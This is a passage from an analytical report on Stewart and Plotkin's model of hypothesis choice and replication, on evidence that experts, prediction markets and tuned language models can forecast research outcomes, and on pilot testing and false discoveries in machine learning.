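In the model, the minimum-effort equilibrium exists whenever a new result is rewarded at least as much as a replication. The high-effort equilibrium exists only if the field's methods and theory are good enough. With $b_0$ at 1% and $b_1$ at 25%, Stewart and Plotkin find that it exists only if the lowest attainable false-positive rate is about 8% or less. (The preprint's caption mislabels this rate as the "true positive rate".) If theory is good enough that up to half of the hypotheses can be true, the limit rises above 10%.

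Conversely, if the lowest attainable false-positive rate is 4%, the highest attainable share of true hypotheses must be at least about 14% (own calculation).

Machine learning might not meet the 8% condition. Leaked test data and badly chosen measurements can produce false results that more careful work on the same benchmark won't catch. The false-positive rate might therefore stay at 8% or more regardless of effort, even though that sounds high for a significance test.

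The result also depends on how much a lab slows down when it puts in more effort. With $\eta$ at 0.2, a lab with an effort of 10 does 20% fewer studies than one with minimum effort. If it did half as many studies ($\eta$ = 0.5), there would be no good-science equilibrium with the other values unchanged (own calculation). Half would be a low estimate of the slowdown in machine learning, where every extra seed means another training run.

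Changing the assumption about power weakens the result less. If careful labs detect only 80% of true hypotheses ($\gamma$ = 1.25), the equilibrium still exists, but its effort level falls to about 5 and the share of false results rises to 19% (own calculation).

The good-science equilibrium is stable against small changes in effort, but may not be against large ones. In the simulations, effort changes by one unit per mutation, and the mathematical analysis tests only small departures from what everyone else does. A lab that jumps from an effort of 7 to an effort of 1 publishes 4.8 times as many papers (own calculation), so other labs would have good reason to copy it.

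Such a jump could happen if a new lab leader arrived from a field with looser standards, or if a group started publishing whatever an automated system produces. The model's protection against gradual decline doesn't cover these cases. The barrier also isn't very high for labs that move in small steps. A lab at an effort of 2 publishes only 11% less than one at the peak, and one further step down raises its output more than fivefold (own calculations).

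### Combining choice with replication

Replication can make jumping to minimum effort unattractive, because nearly everything a careless lab publishes is false. The preprint keeps the 2016 model's penalty of 100 points for a failed replication. When the replicating lab is careful, about 95% of false results fail to replicate. The jump then stops raising a lab's average payoff once each paper has roughly a 0.9% chance of being retested. If the penalty were 10 points, the chance would have to be about 9% (own calculations, ignoring the small rewards for replications).

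These are averages, and in the 2016 model careless labs that escaped detection could still be copied. They also depend on the other labs being careful. In a collapsed field, replication can't help, because the labs doing the retesting also declare everything true, so false results never fail and no lab is penalized.

Stewart and Plotkin tested hypothesis choice combined with replication in a simulated field where choice alone did not stop effort from collapsing. When labs also spent 10% of their studies on replication, effort rose and false positives became rare. Replication without choice did not prevent the collapse. The caption gives the lowest attainable false-positive rate in this experiment as 4%, which is probably a misprint, since choice alone was enough at that value in the earlier simulation.

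However, Stewart and Plotkin find that high rates of replication can move a field from the good-science equilibrium back to the bad one. In their model, each replication earns a lab 0.2 points regardless of how carefully it was done, much as in Kohrt and colleagues' corrected version of the 2016 simulation.

The preprint avoids this problem in a version where an outside agency does the replications and labs earn nothing for them. More replication then consistently widens the range of conditions from which a field reaches the good-science equilibrium. However, the agency has to test carefully, and in the equations its effort equals the labs', so it would not help a field that had collapsed.

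The mathematical analysis predicts that labs will stop replicating if they can choose how much to replicate. At an effort of 7, a study of a new hypothesis has about a 25% chance of producing a paper worth one point, so on average it earns more than a replication, which earns a certain 0.2 points (own calculation). In the simulations, however, the replication rate rose to around 10% and stayed there. Stewart and Plotkin describe the two results as similar, but 10% is rather different from zero. One possible reason for the difference is that selection against replication is weak. A lab that uses 10% of its studies for replication earns only about 2% less (own calculation, before penalties), and random changes can push the rate up from zero but not below it.

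From these results, Stewart and Plotkin draw four recommendations:

1. Develop a theoretical framework that lets labs distinguish strong hypotheses from weak ones, at a cost.
2. Don't rely on replication alone.
3. Recognise that fields have different needs. A field with better methods can manage with weaker theory, up to a point.
4. Treat bad science as a danger in every field.

The last of these has the strongest support, since the low-effort equilibrium exists for almost any parameter values. The advice about replication agrees with the 2016 model, although in both models it depends on how labs earn credit for replicating. Only the recommendation to develop theory is new, and it depends on the assumption that the effort a lab puts into choosing hypotheses also makes its tests stricter.

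### If choosing and testing are separate

A lab could choose its hypotheses carefully and then test them badly. It might spend months working out which training method ought to succeed, then compare it once with an untuned baseline. The model can't represent this case, because it uses a single number for the effort put into choosing hypotheses and the effort put into testing them. Nothing in *Inexactitude in Science* suggests that the two have to go together. It describes building models to generate hypotheses, which is a different activity from testing them.

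Now give each lab two numbers, $e_c$ for the effort it puts into choosing and $e_t$ for the effort it puts into testing. If $s$ is the number of studies it can do per step, its output is

$$s\,\bigl[\,b(e_c)\,w(e_t) + (1-b(e_c))\,\alpha(e_t)\,\bigr]$$

Raising testing effort lowers the false-positive rate and does not raise power or $s$, and no other part of the formula responds to effort. So whatever a lab's hypotheses are like, it can publish more by testing them less carefully, and selection drives testing effort down to its minimum.

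At that point every hypothesis passes, true or false, so the quality of the hypotheses no longer affects how many papers the lab publishes. Choosing them still takes time, so selection reduces the effort labs put into choosing as well, and the good-science equilibrium no longer exists (own argument).

The loss is large even if lax testing saves no time. Starting from an effort of 7 for both choosing and testing hypotheses, a lab that cuts its testing effort to 2 publishes 10% more papers. One that cuts it to 1 publishes four times as many, and 78% of them are false. If it also stops choosing hypotheses carefully, its output rises by another fifth and 99% of its papers are false (own calculations).

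A loose connection between choosing hypotheses carefully and testing them carefully isn't enough to save the equilibrium. Carefulness may well be a habit, as a defender of the model could argue, so that people who think hard about what to test usually test it properly. But if some labs inherit or develop lower testing effort without lower choosing effort, they publish more and others copy them. A strong connection makes such labs rare, which slows the decline without stopping it (own argument).

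When the effort spent choosing hypotheses is separate from the effort spent testing them, strict tests make choosing worthwhile, whereas in Stewart and Plotkin's model the benefits of choosing keep tests strict. Suppose that conferences or funders hold the false-positive rate at 4.7%, and that only choosing takes time. A lab then does best with a choosing effort of about 8, and 22% of its hypotheses are true. If the false-positive rate is 50%, the best choosing effort is about 2, and 14% are true (own calculations).

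Replication could also keep tests strict without outside rules, by making the expected penalty for a false positive larger than the reward. With a penalty of 100 points and careful retesting, each paper would need a little over a 1% chance of being retested, or somewhat more if strict tests take extra time (own calculation). Choosing among hypotheses would then be useful because it makes more of the results true, but it would no longer be what keeps labs' tests strict.

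### Dependence on the shape of the test formula

When $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the equations for testing become essentially those of the 2016 model. Stewart and Plotkin also ran this case, and effort collapsed even when labs could choose their hypotheses.

In the earlier formula, once efficacy reaches 1, power and the false-positive rate are both 100% however careful a lab is. They call this a "pathology" and say it doesn't reflect reality in any scientific field. The objection is fair, because selection can't keep a test strict if care can't make it stricter.

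But the objection applies only when efficacy reaches 1. In the version of the 2016 model that held power at 0.8, care did make tests stricter. If effort also improved labs' hypotheses in that version, according to Stewart and Plotkin's formula for $b(e)$, cutting effort would still raise output at every level of effort, even if maximum effort guaranteed a true hypothesis (own calculation). So fixing the pathology isn't enough to explain why choice works in the new model.

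The rest of the explanation seems to be the shape of the test formula. In the new model with $\theta$ at 25, increasing effort from 1 to 2 cuts the false-positive rate from 100% to 7.8%. In the 2016 model, the same increase cuts it from 67% to 57%, and the rate keeps falling gradually up to very high levels of effort. Labs in the new model therefore lose nearly all of their false positives in one step. After that, they lose few papers by increasing effort, and the improvement in hypotheses can make up for the loss. Labs in the 2016 model keep losing false positives long after their hypotheses have almost stopped improving.

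Nobody appears to have measured which curve is closer to real research. In machine learning, some precautions take little effort and remove a lot of error, such as checking whether the test set is in the training data. These resemble the new formula. Others require repeated effort, such as running extra seeds and tuning every baseline separately, and these resemble the old formula.

In *Inexactitude in Science*, Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge that the model's assumptions "may not usefully capture reality". They also say that the tipping point surprised them, because they hadn't seen it when they wrote down the equations.

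### Later work on choosing what to test

No published critique seems to address the model directly. Wu and colleagues list it among several possible remedies for weak methods that may be worth exploring empirically. They say it lets labs invest effort in developing theory as well as in publication. A reader could easily take this to mean two separate investments, but the model's equations don't allow that.

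*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) extends the 2016 approach by adding evaluators who adapt to what authors do, and examines when the two reinforce each other. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, by contrast, the rule for what gets published is fixed.

Replication offers a different route to careful work. In *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications*, Ventura (2022) argues that scientists will work more carefully if they expect others to check them. The model divides scientists into those who test new hypotheses and those who replicate old studies. Scientists of the same type compete for the same jobs and funds, so each type does better when it is rare, and both can persist. If a new finding earns twice as much credit as a replication, but replicators publish every study and the other scientists publish one in four, the basic version of the model settles with two thirds of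 scientists doing replications (own calculation from Ventura's formula). Reducing the bias against negative results can raise that share further.

This differs from Stewart and Plotkin's analysis, in which labs give up replication when new results are better rewarded. Stewart and Plotkin don't assume that replicators benefit from being rare. If Ventura is right that they do, the penalties needed to keep tests strict might arise without a policy that forces anyone to replicate. However, a community in which two thirds of members are replicators doesn't look much like machine learning.

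None of these models of replication accounts for whether a true hypothesis was worth testing. Stewart and Plotkin give a lab one point for any positive result, so a lab could raise its base rate most easily by testing things everybody already believes, such as whether more training data reduces errors. A field could then have very few false positives because its researchers had stopped asking difficult questions. Stewart and Plotkin say that a theory has to provide new information and not merely repeat its own assumptions, but their equations don't reward novelty.

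Wu and colleagues describe a model by O'Connor that addresses this more directly. In the model, some labs do safe work with dependable rewards, and others do risky work that usually fails but brings large rewards when it succeeds. Risky labs can spread if they can reliably pass on what made them successful, because the few that succeed have a disproportionate influence on the next generation. If success is hard to repeat, selection favours the safe labs.

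Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021), in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, question whether theory should guide the choice of experiments. They simulated agents that run experiments, form theories and learn from each other, and compared several strategies for choosing the next experiment. The agents that chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories.

Their result is compatible with Stewart and Plotkin's because the two models measure different things. An agent that explores at random may run many experiments that find nothing and still form an accurate picture of the world, while a lab that tests only hypotheses that are likely under its theory may publish few false positives but learn little about where the theory fails. Stewart and Plotkin also assume that effort leads a lab to hypotheses that are more often true, but whether real researchers can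 choose that well has to be tested empirically.

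## Whether researchers can tell in advance which hypotheses are true

Stewart and Plotkin's model assumes that labs that put in more effort are better at telling true hypotheses from false ones before the main test. In their main example, a lab with an effort of 7 raises the share of true hypotheses among those it tests from 1% to about 22%.

Foresight is different from calibration. If 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, someone who gives each of them a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. Someone who gives every true hypothesis a 90% chance and every false one 80% is badly calibrated, but a lab could use those forecasts to avoid every false hypothesis. Foresight also differs from a taste for interesting ideas, since an idea can be exciting mainly because it would matter a lot if true.

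Suppose a forecaster approves a share $s$ of the true hypotheses and a smaller share $f$ of the false ones. If a lab tests only the approved hypotheses, the odds that a tested hypothesis is true rise by a factor of $s/f$. Raising the probability from 1% to 22% requires multiplying the odds by about 27. To achieve this, a forecaster who judges true and false hypotheses equally well would have to be right more than 96% of the time (own calculations).

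### Forecasting which published results will replicate

Much of the evidence on foresight comes from prediction markets in the social sciences. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of success. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) reports on markets for 44 psychology studies that other teams were repeating. The markets predicted about 70% of the outcomes correctly, according to the press release *Prediction markets can help identify research results* (2015), and did better than a survey of the same traders.

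*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes another prediction market, which Camerer and colleagues ran for their 2018 project. They repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, and 13 replicated. If a price above 50% is read as a prediction that an experiment would replicate, the market was right about 18 of the 21.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these two projects with two others. The markets were right about 76 of 104 outcomes (73%), and surveys of the experts were right about 68 of 103 (66%). About half of the results in such projects replicate, so guessing would be right about half the time. The markets' lead over guessing is too large to be plausibly due to luck, but their lead over the surveys could be (own calculation).

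In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to choose which studies to replicate. 162 social scientists traded on whether each of 41 online experiments would replicate, knowing that the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest would be chosen for replication. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

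Social scientists can therefore predict replications to some extent. But forecasting whether a published result will replicate is easier than picking an untested idea, because the forecaster can read the original result, including a p-value that an untested idea doesn't yet have. If the original tests had 80% power, a p-value of 0.001 is about 32 times as strong evidence for a hypothesis as a p-value of 0.04 (own calculation). A trader who knew no psychology could do fairly well by reading p-values, and Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-values were related to replication outcomes.

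*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* comes closer to the harder task. Its markets covered 22 hypotheses in a US defence research programme that tested established social theories with new experiments. Neither the markets nor a survey predicted the outcomes well. One small programme with a few dozen active traders can't show that such forecasts always fail, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 73% applies to untested ideas.

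### Forecasting which machine learning idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether the results of machine learning experiments can be predicted. (This is not the Wen who compared optimizers.) They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each pair came from a single paper, so that differences between experimental setups wouldn't decide the answer.

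They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave each of them the pairs on one topic, such as reasoning or alignment. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%.

This could be bad luck, since with 45 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 64%. But the experts didn't agree with each other much either. An expert's answer matched the group's majority vote 75.1% of the time. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority (own calculations).

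Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 60.0% for experts, found by keeping only the best expert on each topic. They chose the best experts using the same 45 pairs, which inflates the score just as reporting the best of several training runs does. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will score 69% on average (own calculation). The 60% is therefore no evidence that even the best experts could predict better than chance.

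A language model did better after training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it use summaries of related papers. It was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), and for 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs. Its accuracy on the 45 pairs alone isn't quite significantly better than chance (p = 0.07, own calculation), but chance is very unlikely to explain its accuracy on the larger set.

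Wen and colleagues say that untuned models did no better than random guessing, with GPT-4.1 scoring about 52%. However, they asked each model about every pair of methods twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%, so GPT-4.1's predictions may have been better than chance.

A more serious problem is that the outcomes come from published tables. If a paper's method won only because the baseline was badly tuned, Wen and colleagues still count that method as the better one. A system trained on such outcomes learns to predict which method researchers will report as better, which is not always the better method. Wen and colleagues did check whether the system used simpler shortcuts, such as preferring newer ideas. Across 289 shortcuts suggested by a language model, the system averaged 81.3% accuracy when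 the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so it may have relied partly on shortcuts, but not entirely.

They also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, each paired with its baseline. It picked the winner for 21 (63.6%), which is compatible with chance (p = 0.16, own calculation). This accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of them failed, always picking the baseline would have been just as accurate.

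The table shows how useful forecasts of this quality would be in Colquhoun's example, where 10% of hypotheses are true and 36% of positive results are false. It assumes that forecasters would do just as well with untested hypotheses, and that they judge true and false ones equally well.

| Forecaster | Right | Odds multiplied by | True among tested | False among positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on machine learning pairs | 48.9% | 1.0 | 10% | 37% |
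| Tuned model, same pairs | 64.4% | 1.8 | 17% | 24% |
| Markets on replications | 73% | 2.7 | 23% | 17% |
| Tuned model, all pairs | 77% | 3.3 | 27% | 14% |
| Foresight in Stewart and Plotkin's example | 96% | 27 | 75% | 2% |

Even modest foresight would help a good deal. A lab that judged hypotheses correctly 73% of the time would halve its share of false results, although it would also discard 27% of the true hypotheses. But nothing in these experiments comes close to a factor of 27. I calculated these figures from the accuracies.

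A lab with a weak forecaster could still raise the share of true hypotheses among those it tests by testing only the highest-rated ones. Suppose that 1% of candidates are true and that the forecaster, given a true and a false hypothesis, picks the true one 77% of the time. For 22% of the tested hypotheses to be true, the lab would have to test only the highest-rated one in about 2,300 candidates (own calculation, assuming normally distributed ratings).

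None of these experiments varied how much effort people put into a forecast, so they can't show whether more effort makes forecasts more accurate. The closest test varied what the language model read. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 42% to 53% when it read summaries of whole papers, but fell to 39% when it read only abstracts. Training on past outcomes improved accuracy much more. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model to write out its own reasoning first, accuracy was only 48%. Perhaps foresight in this field comes mainly from having seen many ideas succeed and fail. If so, human researchers are at a disadvantage because so few failures are published.

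*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small tuned models match or outperform leading general-purpose models at a similar task built from public leaderboards. The paper doesn't show how much such forecasts help people choose ideas.

### Rating ideas before and after the experiment

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. Expert reviewers had already rated the ideas on paper. Si and colleagues assigned each idea at random to a researcher working on that topic, who spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and writing them up. New reviewers then rated the results without knowing who had come up with the idea.

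| Average rating for effectiveness (1–10) | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas by people | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Ideas by a language model | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

For the ideas by people, the early ratings were almost exactly right on average but had almost no relation to which ideas turned out well. For the language model's ideas, the ratings were also much too high. A lab that used the early ratings to choose between the two groups would have preferred the language model's ideas, which later scored lower on average, though that difference wasn't significant when each idea counted once.

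Early excitement ratings were no better at predicting later ones, with correlations of 0.21 for people's ideas and -0.32 for the language model's.

The samples are small, so researchers may still have moderate foresight. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about -0.25 to 0.54. Noise in the reviews also tends to make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If both sets of ratings were as noisy as those of the NeurIPS committees, whose average scores correlated at 0.55, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.28 (own calculations).

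The early reviewers may not have been making pure forecasts either. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and rated the idea by how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Labs probably choose ideas in a similar way, but a researcher asked only for the probability of success might predict more accurately.

### How many proposed improvements are real

How much a lab gains from foresight depends on how many of its hypotheses would be true without it. Dreber and colleagues worked backwards from market prices to estimate this for psychology, and calculated that the median hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before its first test. Machine learning has no comparable estimate, but a few studies have systematically retested published ideas.

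Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested changes to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They added each change to a model of about 223 million parameters, using the same code and training settings throughout. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 ended training with a lower error than the baseline. Only ten did so by more than the likely noise between runs, and four of those ten needed more parameters or ran more slowly. Five of the remaining six are versions of the same idea, a gated activation function (own counts).

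To check whether their retest was fair, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the baseline. But some of the variants, such as those that share weights between layers, were meant to save memory, so it's unfair to count them as failed attempts to improve quality. Many of the changes that helped had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that some improvements are real but depend on implementation details.

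Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise on models of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 modifications, most of them newer (they count 20 by including the baseline). They averaged scores over 12 benchmarks and used three baseline runs to measure the noise. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, and two of these remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

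Those two results are less certain than they look, because three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Once the test accounts for that, a single run must beat the baseline by about five standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, and none did. Softpick, the better of the two, also had three runs of its own. Their p-value was 0.0053, but multiplying it by 19 gives 0.10 (own calculations).

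However, Zhao and colleagues trained seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would have made them all look better. Still, 0.9 points is more than four times the standard deviation they measured at the smaller size. Several of the modifications probably do help a little, and the first test was too small to show it.

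| Retest of published methods | Methods | Held up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues, any lower error | 51 | 15 | 29% |
| Narang and colleagues, beyond noise and at no extra cost | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues, before correction | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Zhao and colleagues, after correction | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| Bao and Bindschaedler, private training | 11 | 7 | 64% |

The base rate, meaning the share of ideas that are true before any test, should be lower than these shares, because nearly all the methods came from papers that presented them as useful, so most had already passed some kind of test. How much lower depends on how strict that first test was. If between 12% and 30% of published architecture changes are real, the base rate was between about 1% and 3%, assuming the original tests had a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80%. It was between 6% and 18% if the original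 researchers simply declared the higher score the winner, so that half of the useless ideas passed (own calculations).

Colquhoun's 10% lies within this wide range. The range is only right if the retests were, and they may have been too harsh. Apart from a few exceptions in the older study, neither team tuned the settings for each modification, so an idea that needs its own settings would look false. The range also covers only architecture changes, and there seems to be no comparable retest of AI safety hypotheses.

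The ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues hadn't been selected for publication, so their scores show more directly how well a typical idea works. On the reviewers' scale, 3 means mostly no better than existing methods and 5 means mixed results. The averages were 4.8 and 4.1, so the typical idea did not clearly work.

### Models that favour random choice or fewer replications

Even if researchers have a good theory, it may be unwise to choose experiments based on it. In the simulation by Dubova and colleagues, agents that tried to confirm their theory, refute it, settle disagreements between theories, or explore something new did worse than agents that chose experiments at random. *Against theory-motivated data collection in science* (2022), a conference abstract about the model, describes an "illusion of epistemic success" in which these agents' theories fitted the data they had collected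 but badly misrepresented the world.

*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) uses research on how well people read charts as an example. One researcher compares the kinds of chart that a theory suggests, while another picks the charts, reading tasks and data at random. The first may learn a lot about a few kinds of chart and wrongly assume that the rest are similar. The second gets a more representative sample, like a pollster who calls random numbers instead of asking friends.

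Foresight is also hard to measure when researchers choose their own experiments. A researcher who tests only ideas close to what she already knows may predict most of her results correctly and conclude that her theory is good. To find out whether it is, somebody has to check her predictions for experiments she didn't choose.

Random choice works in the simulation because the agents learn something from every experiment about the world they want to describe. It would work much worse for a team looking for a better training method. Most random changes to a network would do nothing or break it, and testing one would give the team little information about the next.

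Lewandowsky and Oberauer question whether a field should want most of its published results to replicate. In a large 2026 project, 55.1% of 274 social and behavioural science claims replicated. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* makes the related point that calling this rate low requires some idea of what an acceptable rate would be.

In *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, Lewandowsky describes how he and Oberauer simulated a scientific community under different rules for replication. Publishing first and replicating only the findings that attracted interest produced knowledge more efficiently than replicating every finding before publication. This was mainly because they assumed that scientists find some published results more interesting than others, so the community could avoid spending money on checking results that nobody would use.

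The size of the saving depends on how many first tests come out positive. In Colquhoun's example, 1,000 first tests produce 125 positive results. Replicating all of them takes 1,125 studies in total, while replicating only the most interesting tenth takes about 1,012. That saves 10% (own calculation), or more if replications cost more than first tests.

Their argument depends on interesting results being retested. In social psychology, only about a quarter of results replicated in one large project, and *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020), a critical reply, calls it surprising that such a field could count as robust. Machine learning also meets this condition poorly, since thousands of papers cited Doc2Vec while doubts about its results remained scattered across the internet. Unchecked results do more harm if people use the literature in bulk, for example to train a system that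 forecasts which ideas will work.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer distinguish discovery-oriented from theory-testing research. In discovery-oriented research, scientists look for new effects with little theory to guide them. Most of their hypotheses will be false, and a failure counts against only the idea tested. In theory-testing research, the hypothesis follows from a theory, so a failure also counts against the theory. A good theory raises the base rate of true hypotheses, but a bad one could make it lower than random search would. Much work on new architectures looks discovery-oriented, because a failed modification rarely refutes anything more general.

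The models reach different conclusions mostly because they answer different questions:

| Model | What researchers choose | What counts as success | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and Plotkin | Hypotheses to test | Few false results in print | Effort finds true hypotheses and makes tests stricter |
| Dubova and colleagues | Experiments to run | A theory that is accurate everywhere | Every experiment is informative |
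| Lewandowsky and Oberauer | Results to replicate | Knowledge gained per study | People use only interesting results, and retest them |

A field could draw on more than one of them. For example, a lab could use a theory to help choose which methods to develop, but choose the datasets for testing them at random.

### How people react to competition

The models of competing labs are built on the assumption that rewards for output make tests less careful. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested a similar assumption with people. Participants had to guess the true state of a small artificial world, and could either guess quickly or gather more data to improve their chances of being right. In one condition, they earned a reward for every correct guess. In the other, a competitor could take the reward by guessing correctly first,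 as when another team publishes the same finding first.

People facing a competitor collected less data before guessing and were wrong more often. In another part of the experiment, Tiokhin and Derex had participants solve arithmetic problems to get each piece of data, to test whether competition also made them work faster, but the evidence was inconclusive.

Competition therefore lowered the quality of tests within a single experiment, without careless labs having to outlive careful ones. This supports the worry behind the models, though a short game with small stakes can't show how large the effect is in real laboratories. The participants also didn't choose which questions to work on, so the experiment can't show whether choosing them would have made participants more careful.

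No experiment with people appears to have directly compared choosing among hypotheses with being given better ones. A game like this one could be adapted to do it. Some participants would be given mostly true hypotheses, while others could spend time separating good hypotheses from bad ones. Both groups would compete for rewards and decide how much data to collect before announcing a result. If Stewart and Plotkin are right, the participants who have to choose should keep testing carefully while the others become careless, and a smaller share of the choosing group's announced results should be false. If choosing and testing are separate habits, both groups should become equally careless, and the group given better hypotheses should announce fewer false results.

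## What hypothesis-selection practices change in machine learning

Machine learning researchers already choose among hypotheses, though they rarely call it that. They try an idea briefly before testing it fully, or on a small model before a large one. Some derive predictions from theory, list rival explanations, write down a forecast, or have a language model rank ideas. People often recommend preregistration and registered reports alongside these practices, but those constrain the test and don't improve the hypothesis.

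| Practice | Main cost | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small pilot runs | Computing, and some true ideas lost | Base rate of the ideas that reach the main test |
| Small models before large ones | Ideas lost that work only at scale | Base rate, if a large test follows |
| Predictions from theory | Researchers' time | Base rate, and the false-positive rate if the prediction is precise |
| Listing rival explanations | Extra control experiments | False-positive rate of claims about causes |
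| Forecasting the result | A few minutes | Nothing, unless the lab acts on the forecast |
| Ranking ideas made by AI | Very little | Base rate, if the ranking beats chance |
| Preregistration | Planning time and less freedom | False-positive rate |
| Registered reports | Review before the experiment | False-positive rate, and which results get published |

None of these makes the main test more powerful, although a lab can spend what it saves on a larger one.

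### A pilot compared with a replication

If a pilot screened Colquhoun's 1,000 hypotheses and passed 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, the main test would receive 80 true hypotheses and 270 false ones, raising the base rate from 10% to 23%. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 64 of the true hypotheses and 13 or 14 of the false ones would test positive, so the false discovery rate would fall from 36% to 17%.

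The lab could instead skip the pilot and have another team independently repeat each positive result, which would lower the rate to 3%, as calculated earlier.

The table compares the computing required, counting one full test as one unit. If runs in the pilot and the main test are equally noisy, a pilot this accurate needs about 30% as many runs as the main test. All figures are this report's own calculations.

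| Procedure | Computing | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test only | 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Pilot, then main test | 650 | 64 | 14 | 17% |
| Main test, then replication | 1,125 | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| Pilot, main test, then replication | 728 | 51 | 1 | 1% |
| Pilot on the final benchmark | 650 | 64 | 135 | 68% |

The pilot and the replication each lose a fifth of the true ideas. Replication removes many more false findings because it is a stricter test, while the pilot saves money because it comes before the expensive step. A lab that does both spends 27% less than one that tests everything once, and almost none of its findings are false. But it ends up with 51 true findings instead of 80.

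In the last row, the team runs its pilot on the same benchmark as the main test, and half of the false ideas that survive the pilot also pass the main test. Reusing the benchmark can't produce a pass rate this high by itself. If the main test passes 5% of all 900 false ideas, at most 45 of the 270 that survive the pilot can pass it, or 17%, and the false discovery rate would be at most 41%. The rate reaches 68% only if the team also adapts its ideas to the benchmark during the pilot. Trying about 14 independent variants of a useless idea and keeping the best would be enough (own calculations).

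New test items don't fully solve this if they come from the same source. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program while checking their progress on data from 2006. On other data from 2006, the 446 runs that followed the rules gained an average of 0.028 over the starting program, and none scored below it. On data from 2007, the average gain was 0.009 and 33 runs scored below the starting program, although the starting program did as well on the 2007 data as on the 2006 data. About a third of the average gain therefore carried over to data from a different year, which is the improvement most users would care about.

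### How accurate real pilots are

The pilot in the example multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 2.7, about as much as the prediction markets did for replications. Many pilots in machine learning probably raise the odds less, because they consist of one or two noisy runs.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that improve an AI agent without retraining it. A language model proposes changes to the agent's written instructions, and the system tests each change on some tasks and keeps those that score higher. The researchers generated 100 candidate instructions for a set of command-line tasks and ran each one many times to measure its true quality. Some helped, and picking the best of the 100 for each task gave a success rate about 3 percentage points higher than luck alone would produce.

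But a system that compares candidates on only one run each can't tell which is better. Given two candidates, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time. Language models that judged the candidates did no better, at 45 to 49%. A pilot like this passes true and false ideas equally often, so it doesn't change the base rate. If it passes half of each, the lab loses half of its true findings and its false discovery rate stays at 36% (own calculation).

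Zeng and colleagues also calculated how many runs a useful comparison needs. In nine papers on such systems, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power takes about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of their four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest. Only six of the 171 results in those papers averaged more than one run of the method.

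The same thing happened in smaller projects. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified coding agents came out ahead in pilots and were then tested on new tasks. Two scored slightly worse than the original. The third scored 4.1 points higher, but not consistently enough across software projects to count as an improvement. The agents in *Athanor* (2026), a system for automated research on model training, reran 23 of their best candidates with new seeds. The first run had scored higher for 19 of the 23, which is very unlikely unless selection inflated the first scores (p = 0.003, own calculation).

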